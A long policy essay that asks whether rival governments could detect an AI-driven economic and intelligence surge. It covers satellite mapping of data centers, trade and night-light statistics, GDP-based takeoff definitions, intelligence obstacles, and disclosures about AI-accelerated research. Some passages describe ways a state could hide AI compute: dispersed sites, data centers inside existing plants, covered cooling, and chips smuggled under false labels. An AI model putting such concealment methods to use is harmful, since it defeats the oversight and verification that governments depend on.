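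When Epoch published its estimate in November 2026, Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The share is now about 5.5 percent because Colossus 2 has grown. Horinger has nearly 14 percent as much IT power as Colossus 2, so much of the gap in computing capacity comes from Huawei's weaker chips. The type of chip is therefore the most important assumption in the estimate. If the same buildings held the Nvidia chips that Abilene uses, 170 megawatts would support about 210,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the estimate's interval. The cooling towers would look the same with either type of chip. Epoch projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

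Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is fairly good evidence that China had no counterpart to Colossus 2 in those regions, but it doesn't rule out a site elsewhere or one that didn't look like a data center.

### Whether a large buildout could stay secret

When Epoch launched the database, it argued that large data centers are discoverable because it's "hard to hide the massive chillers" they need. The evidence for this is strong when analysts know where to look, but weaker when someone is trying to conceal a site. Epoch learned of most of its sites from news or company statements, and few of the owners had any reason to hide them. The Federation's analyst thinks it may not be feasible to find even a very large data center from images alone, because the buildings can look too generic.

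Epoch's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent (90 percent confidence interval, 30 to 79 percent). Some of the rest may be missing because Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes those that will reach at least about 100 megawatts. But Epoch also acknowledges that smaller sites are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of computing. It estimates its coverage by comparing the sites it knows with total chip sales, so it can tell roughly how much computing it has not located, but not where that computing is.

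A country that tried to hide its computing by dividing one training run among large campuses would not conceal much. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 megawatts each. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise argues that each data center would still be too big to keep secret.

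Much smaller sites would be harder to spot, but slow connections between them make training difficult. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates. Over a typical internet connection, each update to a model of just 600 million parameters would take about ten minutes to synchronize, unless the sites exchanged less data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that methods for exchanging less data make dispersed training feasible at about three times the cost, while single frontier-scale sites are too large to hide.

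That extra cost applies to training. Once a model is finished, its owner can run copies in many places, and the copies have little need to communicate. In a growth surge, much of the computing would go to AI systems doing ordinary work, so small sites could do a large part of it. Together, they would still need as many chips as large sites doing the same work, and nearly as much electricity. Matching Colossus 2 with 50-megawatt sites would take about 25 of them, each with its own power connection, cooling and staff. A country could probably keep some of these sites secret, but hiding all of them would be much harder, and its chip purchases might reveal the total.

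Putting a data center in an existing building would remove the earliest warning sign, cleared land. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that one of the buildings at Colossus 2 was a logistics warehouse and that Colossus 1 powered up four months after its first mobile generators arrived. A government could also put chips inside a steelworks or another plant that already draws a lot of power. The plant's electricity use might then barely change, but the plant would need new cooling and would have to give up some of its normal output, so observers might notice trucks bringing in less ore.

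Some designs hide the cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as the power used per rack rises. Water-cooled chillers often sit indoors, and substations in China often have a roof over them. Images would still show a large building, but an analyst could be unable to tell how much computing it contains.

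Epoch's claim holds for a single gigawatt campus, which would be very difficult to build unnoticed in a country that rivals watch closely. The claim is much less certain if the same computing capacity is spread across dozens of ordinary-looking buildings. No one has publicly tested whether analysts could find a large site that a government tried to hide.

### What China and the United States can see of each other

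China can track American data centers more easily than the United States can track Chinese ones. American companies file permits that local governments often put online, and publicly traded companies must report to investors. Utilities and developers publish their plans, and most of the sites in Epoch's free database are American. A Chinese analyst could reconstruct the history of the Abilene site from public sources without visiting it.

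An American analyst studying China has much less public information to work with. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the capacity delivered so far, is private and does not file the annual report that American regulators require of listed firms. Several of the largest landlords are also private, and most of the sources are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 facilities and estimated China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts for all kinds of data centers, compared with 56 in the United States. Their work shows that much of the information is available to someone willing to collect it, though their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the full results.

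China also publicizes some of its largest projects. Land clearing at Horinger followed an official ceremony, and a local government later announced that one of the buildings had passed its completion filing. In August 2026 the state-run Global Times celebrated the opening of the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Its article, *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), described the campus as complete, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts.

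Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) report in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that most of the Galaxy campus was still under construction when they toured it in September. The first phase provided 120 megawatts, and the plan was for up to 800 megawatts of IT power. As in Ajman, the public announcement was ahead of construction. The campus is cooled without central chillers, which could make its capacity harder to estimate from overhead images.

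Fast construction in China gives American analysts less time to detect new data centers. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100-megawatt data centers in under a year. A site that size could be built and running between two updates of an infrequently revised assessment. Some of China's computing is also abroad, where its companies lease data centers and rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers. Those buildings are easier to see, but an image cannot show who is using them.

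Both governments also have spies and classified satellites, so they probably know more than the public record contains, though how much more is unclear. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government lacks information it needs to enforce its chip rules, and offers only the hope that officials have a credible secret estimate. On public evidence alone, China can often learn of an American data center from the plans, while the United States may not learn of a Chinese one until the ground has been cleared.

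## What economic and trade statistics reveal, and how late

Data centers would be the easiest part of an AI growth surge to photograph, but most of the growth would happen in machine shops, steelworks and power stations. Governments and trade associations already count much of what these produce. Binder argues that physical output is a better guide to an industrial explosion than GDP, because prices would collapse once machines made everything and because military power depends on how much a country can build. A rival could collect many of these output figures for free, but some are published more than a year late and others come from the government the rival is trying to assess.

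### Physical output, from steel to robots

The table lists the main public measures. The delays are approximate and run from the end of the period that each figure covers.

| Measure | Publisher | Frequency and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, United States | Energy Information Administration | Hourly, within a day; full monthly data after two months | Hourly data miss power that a site generates for itself |
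| Electricity, China | National Bureau of Statistics | Monthly, after two weeks | Leaves out small producers; the government can withhold it |
| Steel | World Steel Association | Monthly, after three to four weeks | Relies on what producers and governments report |
| Cement | National statistics offices | Monthly, after two weeks (China) to two months or more (United States) | Countries trade little of it, so partners cannot check |
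| Machine tool orders | Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association | Monthly, within two weeks | Misses tools that a country makes for itself |
| Robot installations | International Federation of Robotics | Yearly, after about nine months | Relies on reports from manufacturers |
| Chipmaking equipment | SEMI, the industry's trade association | Quarterly, after two months | Can miss resold and homemade equipment |
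| Port traffic | Port authorities and ship-tracking firms | Monthly, after two to three weeks; ship positions within minutes | Crews can switch off transponders; containers hide their contents |
| Night lights | US government agencies and university researchers | Nightly images within days; monthly averages later | Clouds, summer twilight and sensor changes |

In Binder's model, machinery and metals grow first and electricity last, so orders for machine tools, which cut and shape metal, should be among the earliest signs. A factory has to order its tools before it can make anything. Japanese orders would reveal little about China, however, because China is the world's largest producer of machine tools and its factories could buy them at home. Robot installations would be a more direct sign of automation, but a robot installed in January appears in the federation's yearly report about twenty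 months later. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would more than triple in that time. China's statistics bureau partly fills this gap by publishing monthly output of industrial robots.

The most detailed economic accounts take the longest to appear. Binder notes that the US Census Bureau surveys what industries buy from one another only every five years, and that the latest full tables cover 2017. Old tables can still help check whether a country's figures are consistent. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. An analyst could reverse the calculation to estimate how much machinery a country could be making with its steel and power. The estimate would become less reliable as AI changed how factories worked.

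Electricity use has long served as a check on official growth figures. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, give two examples. Until 2005 the Federal Reserve estimated US industrial production partly from a survey of the power that utilities delivered to factories. In Jamaica, an International Monetary Fund study of electricity use in the 1990s concluded that the economy had grown 2.7 percentage points a year faster than the official 0.3 percent, because the official figure missed informal businesses. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he trusted electricity use, rail freight and bank lending more than GDP.

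Physical figures can still be badly wrong. In 2017 China closed about 140 million tonnes of capacity at illegal furnaces that melted scrap into low-grade steel. Official statistics had left out most of their output, although their capacity exceeded the annual steel production of the United States. The owners were hiding from regulators rather than foreign governments, but the case shows that a large heavy industry can operate for years outside the published totals. Anyone watching only those totals would also have misread the closures, because recorded production rose as legal mills filled the gap.

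### Checking one country's trade against another's

Two customs offices usually record each international shipment, one where it leaves and one where it arrives. Analysts can therefore check a country's figures against its partners', a method called mirror statistics:

gap = exports the seller's country reports − imports the buyer's country reports

Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly, even when both are honest. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, goods may leave in one month and arrive in the next, and a seller may record a transit port as the destination. Analysts therefore look for gaps that are too large to have these causes, or that appear only in particular goods. In 2004 the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong,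 product by product. Reported imports fell further short of reported exports where Chinese taxes were higher, and each extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 percent more evasion.

Mirror statistics would help a rival most if the surging country needed foreign equipment. Even if that country stopped publishing its imports, Japan and Germany would still report the machine tools they sold to it. Governments appear to know that trade figures are easy to check. Economist Luis Martinez, who studies how autocracies inflate their growth figures, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that they inflate public investment and government consumption but avoid inflating numbers that outsiders can verify, such as trade.

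A trading partner may also publish its figures sooner than the US does. The American AI buildout depends heavily on foreign chips, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that imports of AI-related goods surged in the third quarter. US trade figures come out after about five weeks. Taiwan publishes its export figures about a week after each month ends, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, reports its monthly revenue by the tenth of the next month. Chinese analysts can therefore see part of the American buildout in Taiwanese data before Washington reports it.

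The comparison can miss smuggled chips entirely. If a smuggler sends American chips to China through Malaysia and labels them as something else, the American record shows a sale to Malaysia and the Chinese record may show nothing, or an import of ordinary electronics. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, in part by relabeling them with another brand name and falsifying the shipping papers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of those were H100s or similar, they would provide more computing capacity than Huawei's Horinger campus.

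Legal trade can produce equally odd figures. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but the company shipped less than 2 percent of its sales there. Many multinational firms handle their invoices in Singapore, so not every such mismatch indicates smuggling. An analyst who used billing data to locate chips would have placed far too many of them in Singapore.

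### Growth seen from space

Satellite images of night lights don't depend on any government's honesty. Henderson and colleagues used images from US Air Force weather satellites, which passed over every place on Earth each evening between 8:30 and 10 p.m. Government scientists discarded cloudy and moonlit nights and averaged the rest, about 39 a year for a typical spot. This gave each area of just under one square kilometer a brightness score from 0 to 63.

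To turn light into growth, the economists compared changes in brightness with changes in official GDP across countries. They found that a 10 percent increase in light predicts about 3 percent more GDP. In the other direction the relationship is much stronger, since a 10 percent increase in true GDP raises light by slightly more than 10 percent. The two figures differ because changes in recorded light contain a lot of noise, which makes any single change a weak guide to growth. For countries with poor statistics, they combined both sources:

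best estimate = ½ × official growth + ½ × growth predicted from lights

The weights are approximate. The combined estimates, for 1992 to 2006, differed from official growth by up to three percentage points a year.

Martinez used the same kind of data to look for deliberate exaggeration. Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates*, an early version of the study, sets out the method. In simplified form, it estimates:

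ln(GDP) = a + b × ln(lights) + c × autocracy + d × autocracy × ln(lights)

The full version also accounts for fixed differences between countries and changes that affect every country in the same year. If d is above zero, the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in more autocratic countries. The final study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates*. It found that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent.

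Autocracies might instead grow in ways that produce less light. Martinez tested for this by allowing for differences in industry, urbanization and access to electricity, and the result held. The pattern was also stronger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. It was absent in countries that had adopted the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data. China did so in 2015, after the study's data end. Economists still disagree about China, and Martinez cites several studies that found no manipulation or concluded that official figures understated its growth.

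All of this evidence concerns governments that wanted to look stronger. A country might want to look weaker during a surge, to avoid alarming its rivals, and no comparable study shows how well light data would reveal such understatement. A 35 percent exaggeration would also matter little if growth were several times the normal rate.

Newer satellites provide monthly data, which would be more useful to a rival than yearly averages but are very noisy. Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022), in *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, note that in the median developing country, satellites make only about five usable observations of each location a month. They record little or nothing in the far north in summer, and a sensor recalibration in January 2017 made the whole world appear brighter. Beyer and colleagues estimate that in emerging and developing economies, 1 percent more GDP is associated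 with 1.55 percent more light.

By that estimate, growth of 10 percent a year would make a country about 16 percent brighter. In the study's sample of 117 countries, about a quarter of all readings showed at least that much brightening, mostly in countries with far slower growth, so light alone would not reveal the early part of a surge. Growth of 45 percent would make a country about 70 percent brighter, well above the 32 percent that put a reading in the top tenth. A smaller increase may stand out in a large, well-lit country, where readings fluctuate less.

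An automated economy might also produce less light than these estimates imply. Henderson and colleagues attribute the link between light and income partly to people needing light for almost anything they consume in the evening. But robots can work in the dark, and a country that put most of its output into new factories would have little left for brighter streets and shops. Light data might then fail to show much of the growth that a rival most needed to know about.

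### Series that China has stopped publishing

China has repeatedly withdrawn data that outsiders relied on. Its statistics bureau suspended publication of the youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3 percent, and later replaced it with a version that left out students. In 2024 stock exchanges stopped publishing daily figures on foreign money flowing into Chinese shares. Both changes hid bad news, which suggests the motive was more likely embarrassment than strategy.

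Other restrictions would matter more to a rival tracking industry. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from parts of its collection, including statistical yearbooks. In November 2021, as a new data law took effect, the number of ship-position signals available from Chinese coastal stations fell about 90 percent within three weeks. Satellites can still pick up these signals, though less reliably in crowded ports.

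A missing data series can be a warning, as the absence of fission papers from physics journals was for Georgii Flerov in 1942. But it is a much weaker clue when a government often withdraws data for other reasons. If China stopped reporting its industrial robot output, foreign analysts would have to decide whether it was hiding a boom, a slump or a change in method. The most informative pattern might be a government withdrawing several related series at once, such as those for robots, machine tools and electricity, while its imports kept rising.

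### Whether GDP would give a warning

GDP combines all of this activity into one number, and forecasters have often used it to define how suddenly AI might transform the world. AI Impacts quotes a widely used definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In a slow takeoff, world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year, and completes a doubling within eight years before it first doubles within two. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, far above anything the world has sustained. If Christiano is right that takeoff will be slow, rivals would see extraordinary growth in the statistics before the fastest phase began.

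The warning time could still be short. A reply to the online essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple case in which AI's output triples every year and adds to a fixed human output. The table shows this case with human output set at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
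| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output very nearly doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this case is close to the border of Christiano's definition. In the first year, AI adds only 2 percent to output, which would look like a good year for an ordinary economy. Growth becomes hard to dismiss as ordinary in the second or third year. A rival that waited for the four-year doubling to end would have only one year before output doubled again.

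Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, may come before economic growth speeds up at all. Advances in AI would cause both, but the two might require different abilities and take different lengths of time to follow. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to build factories and displace competitors. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be enough to guide a political faction to power.

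Much of this also applies to rivalry between states. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, superpowers in a kind of cold war keep their best AI research off the market, so it strengthens them without increasing output. The essay's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. The comparison is loose, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, since conquest took centuries and its victims had no national statistics to watch. But it shows that a group of states can gain lasting dominance while world output stays on its old trend. Kokotajlo claims only that the decisive moment and the growth surge could be years apart, in either order.

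The United States in late 2026 offers a partial test. AI is already very capable, but the economy has changed much less. Binder noted in August that AI had begun producing original proofs on long-standing problems in mathematics, that researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that the US government had briefly put export controls on one model, Claude Fable 5, because of its hacking abilities. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annualized 4.3 percent, a rate at which output would take more than sixteen years to double. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

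Even the 4.3 percent figure is uncertain. The bureau first estimated 3.4 percent, four weeks after the quarter ended, and raised it to 4.3 percent four weeks later. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* put the previous quarter's growth at 1.5 percent, which the bureau later raised to 2.2 percent. These revisions are nearly half as large as the growth AI adds in the first year of the example above. Quarterly growth also varies widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows it at 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the current quarter.

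The components of growth are more informative than the total. Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annualized 37.4 percent in the first estimate, while investment in housing fell by 3.3 percent. Rainey attributes the fall partly to data centers crowding out home building, which resembles the competition for construction crews that Binder expects early in a surge. But Wiseman blames high mortgage rates, and housing investment had already fallen in most recent quarters. An industrial explosion should show most clearly in manufacturing, but output per hour there grew at an annualized rate of just 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), so the heavy spending on AI is not yet making factories much more productive.

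These figures fit Kokotajlo's argument better than Christiano's, but they can't refute Christiano, whose definition concerns the order of two doublings of world output, neither of which has begun to show. The US government judged an AI model's hacking abilities dangerous enough to restrict its export while national productivity looked ordinary. Those abilities are far from a decisive advantage, but they show that an ability with military uses can arrive well before any change in GDP. A rival that relied on GDP for warning could therefore miss an intelligence explosion entirely. An industrial explosion would eventually show up in GDP, though falling prices could make measured growth lag behind physical output.

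Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI projects a better guide than GDP. Share prices are available almost immediately and reflect investors' expectations as well as what companies have already produced. They also rise in bubbles, so a rival that treated every boom as a surge would raise many false alarms. Orders for machinery and chips take longer to appear but are harder to explain by enthusiasm alone, because buyers have paid for equipment they intend to use.

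## What outsiders cannot see: capability, use and intent

A government watching a rival's AI buildout has to find out whether the rival is building something, how capable it is, and what it is for. Satellite images, permits and trade figures are good evidence of construction, but much poorer evidence of capability and almost no evidence of purpose.

| Question | AI data center | Robot factory |
|---|---|---|
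| Is anyone building it? | Cleared land, substations and cooling equipment show this early | Cleared land, machine tool orders and freight traffic show this early |
| How capable is it? | Outsiders can estimate its computing capacity, but not how good its algorithms are | Outsiders can estimate its size and power use, but not how much each machine makes |
| What is it for? | Training a new model can look the same as serving customers | Making robots for warehouses can look the same as making them for arms plants |

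Even a perfect map of the world's AI chips would leave a government uncertain, as Miles Brundage explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. One country may run a data center on another's soil, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. In simplified form:

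effective computing = number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency of the algorithms

An analyst can estimate the number of chips at a site from its cooling and power, and can make an informed guess at their speed, but cannot observe the efficiency of the algorithms from outside. A developer that doubles algorithmic efficiency gains as much as it would from a second campus of the same size, without visibly changing the site.

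A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses on each problem. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), notes that models can solve many otherwise impossible tasks if they have enough computing power to reason at length. A rival that tests a public model with little computing power could therefore underestimate what the developer can do with the same model.

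### Four obstacles to watching a rival

Arnold describes four obstacles in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The essay criticizes MAIM, but its argument applies to any response that depends on knowing how far a rival has progressed.

Governments tend to watch computing power, chips and data centers because they can count them. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But DeepSeek had hidden very little, having put a preview of R1 online two months earlier and published a technical report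 on the underlying model in December. The episode is better evidence that analysts were watching the wrong things than that a capable developer can stay hidden.

Progress may also be too fast for spies and analysts to follow. Arnold cites Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI surpasses human abilities within minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could collect, check and report evidence in that time. But this is the extreme case, and a takeoff that lasted months would allow at least some warning.

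The number of developers is another obstacle. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and more in Europe, many with several sites. China probably has the easier task, because security at American labs is lax and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. But Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, so Americans can test them directly. Frontier training is also expensive, so a government can concentrate on the few developers that have enough chips.

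Spies could fill some of these gaps, but spying might make relations worse. An agent who can find out how good a rival's model is may also be able to steal it, and the rival cannot tell which the agent intends. Arnold expects states to respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information that understates their progress to avoid sabotage. A government that caught its rival doing this would then have reason to doubt even truthful reports of slow progress.

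### False alarms and missed warnings

These obstacles can lead a country to see a surge that isn't happening or to miss one that is. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. In the example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first.

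A government cannot easily reduce both risks at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has a 5 percent chance of running a dangerous project in any given year. An intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 percent of the years with such a project and in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two alarms in three would be false, even though the service would rarely miss a dangerous project. If it required stronger evidence, it might raise false alarms in only 2 percent of harmless years but miss 40 percent of dangerous projects. About 61 percent of its alarms would then be genuine.

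Arnold argues that when a rival might gain permanent dominance, missing a real warning looks worse than acting on a false one, so a frightened government may act on weak evidence. In his chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection, Karl Mueller emphasizes that leaders act on what they believe about AI, true or not. They might attack because they feared that AI would soon let a rival destroy their nuclear forces, even if no AI could do that.

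### What developers disclosed in late 2026

In late 2026, developers allowed outsiders to learn of two advances that no satellite could have revealed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed employees and studied internal data on computing, test scores and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3, and they guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

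METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Even a rival who stole all of it might therefore not know how fast Anthropic was moving.

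The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When the evaluators included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other models.

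Someone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thinks the public record supported a reading of steady progress apart from a single jump with the model Claude Mythos. That reading no longer holds once the index includes unreleased models that Anthropic was using internally. A foreign government without spies in the company would have had only the public record.

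Anthropic's public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold in the risk report it published in August. In an unpublished version, it gave a central estimate just under twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. This small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges from METR's findings that the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence.

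The other advance was in cryptography. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography.

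Other governments now know that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. They do not know how long Washington has known, so they cannot work out how far behind they were. They could not have learned this from the companies' buildings or electricity use. In February, Pruet and colleagues had warned that discoveries made inside a small data center might be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside". They also described an older case in the same field, in which Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before others described it openly. People made that discovery without a data center, so the problem is older than AI. But Pruet and colleagues point out that science has so far needed many people and large investments, which gave rivals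 some view of the work. AI could remove much of that visibility.

### A robot factory with two possible uses

Even a rival that knew how capable a technology was would not know how its owner would use it. In the RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI has low distinguishability, meaning that observers have difficulty telling a threatening use from a harmless one, because civilian and military systems often do the same thing. AI is also deeply integrated into both the economy and the armed forces, whereas nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe.

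Inspection is hard to accept because military and civilian AI look alike and are widely used. Inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies and military systems, where they would learn commercial and military secrets. If the military versions looked different, rivals could count them from a distance. If the two looked alike but were confined to a few specialized plants, a government could let inspectors in without showing them much else. Vaynman and Volpe call AI's combination of traits a "dead zone" for arms control, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizably different.

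A factory that makes general-purpose robots would pose the same problem. From above, a rival could see the building grow and count the trucks. It might estimate production from power use and deliveries of motors. But the same robots could assemble houses, more robots or missiles, and their owner could reassign them by changing their software. An inspector who saw only warehouse robots at the plant would learn little about what those robots would be doing a year later. A military purpose would become easier to recognize once the robots needed explosives, weapons parts and test ranges, but by then the robots would already have been built.

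Data centers can switch uses even faster. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. A country with a short latency could have a formidable military resource in data centers that mostly answer customers' questions. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone will ever show whether computing is serving civilian or military ends, though some combination of special hardware and software might.

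Intent is harder for outsiders to see than capability or use, because it may not have formed yet. Rivals could read every cabinet paper about a robot factory and still not know what a later government would do with it in ten years.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a long period of uncertainty might be more dangerous than a short one. Her argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When governments cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst and arm in response, and some may strike before the other side grows stronger. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

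Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because there are no missiles to count and much of the progress is in private code and data. Kreps therefore considers the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, when every state suspects its rivals of being close. Faster progress would shorten that period, provided that others could track the progress through published test results, the scale of computing and disclosures about models. AGI might then help leaders predict how rivals would interpret their actions, so that fewer crises would start by mistake.

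Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies already cut corners to keep up with one another. Outside testers once had months with some models before release, but more recently only days or weeks. Governments would feel the same pressure, and automated weapons might escalate a clash before anyone could stop it. Brundage also expects a state to consider attacking if it thinks a rival's AI will soon neutralize its nuclear deterrent or open "a massive gap in economic growth rates". The Cold War became fairly stable only after decades of work on deterrence, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

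Brundage and Kreps both appeal to the Cold War, but it fits Brundage's argument better. The superpowers became safer as they learned to observe and talk to each other, which took time, rather than by building weapons faster. Kreps's case also depends more on openness than on speed. It assumes that rivals can see key measures of progress, but Anthropic withheld the most informative ones, and Kreps concedes that a state that opens up could lose out to one that does not. Without that openness, faster progress would shorten the uncertain period but leave each government less time to correct its mistakes. Kreps's argument is more persuasive for robot factories, because outsiders can count them as they are built.

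### An intelligence explosion before the factories

A surge may be under way before rivals can see any of it. AI can speed up AI research on existing computers, whereas an industrial explosion has to wait for robots, machine tools and power stations.

Recent forecasts put the software loop first by a wide margin. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration that METR found very unexpected. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. One of them, Kokotajlo, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

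In Binder's model, national electricity output takes about two and a half to four and a half years to double once an automated economy starts to expand. If that expansion began in the middle of 2027, the same year as the superhuman researcher, output would double between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Real factories would probably start later, because somebody has to design and build the first robots. A rival tracking steel and electricity output could therefore see an unremarkable economy for several years while its competitor's AI pulled far ahead.

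These forecasts could easily be wrong. Forecasters who underestimated or overestimated the pace before can make the opposite mistake now, and better scores on well-specified tasks may not carry over to all of AI research. If the software loop stalls, a country could still automate its factories with AI that is no longer improving quickly, and the visible growth would come first. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that finding is.

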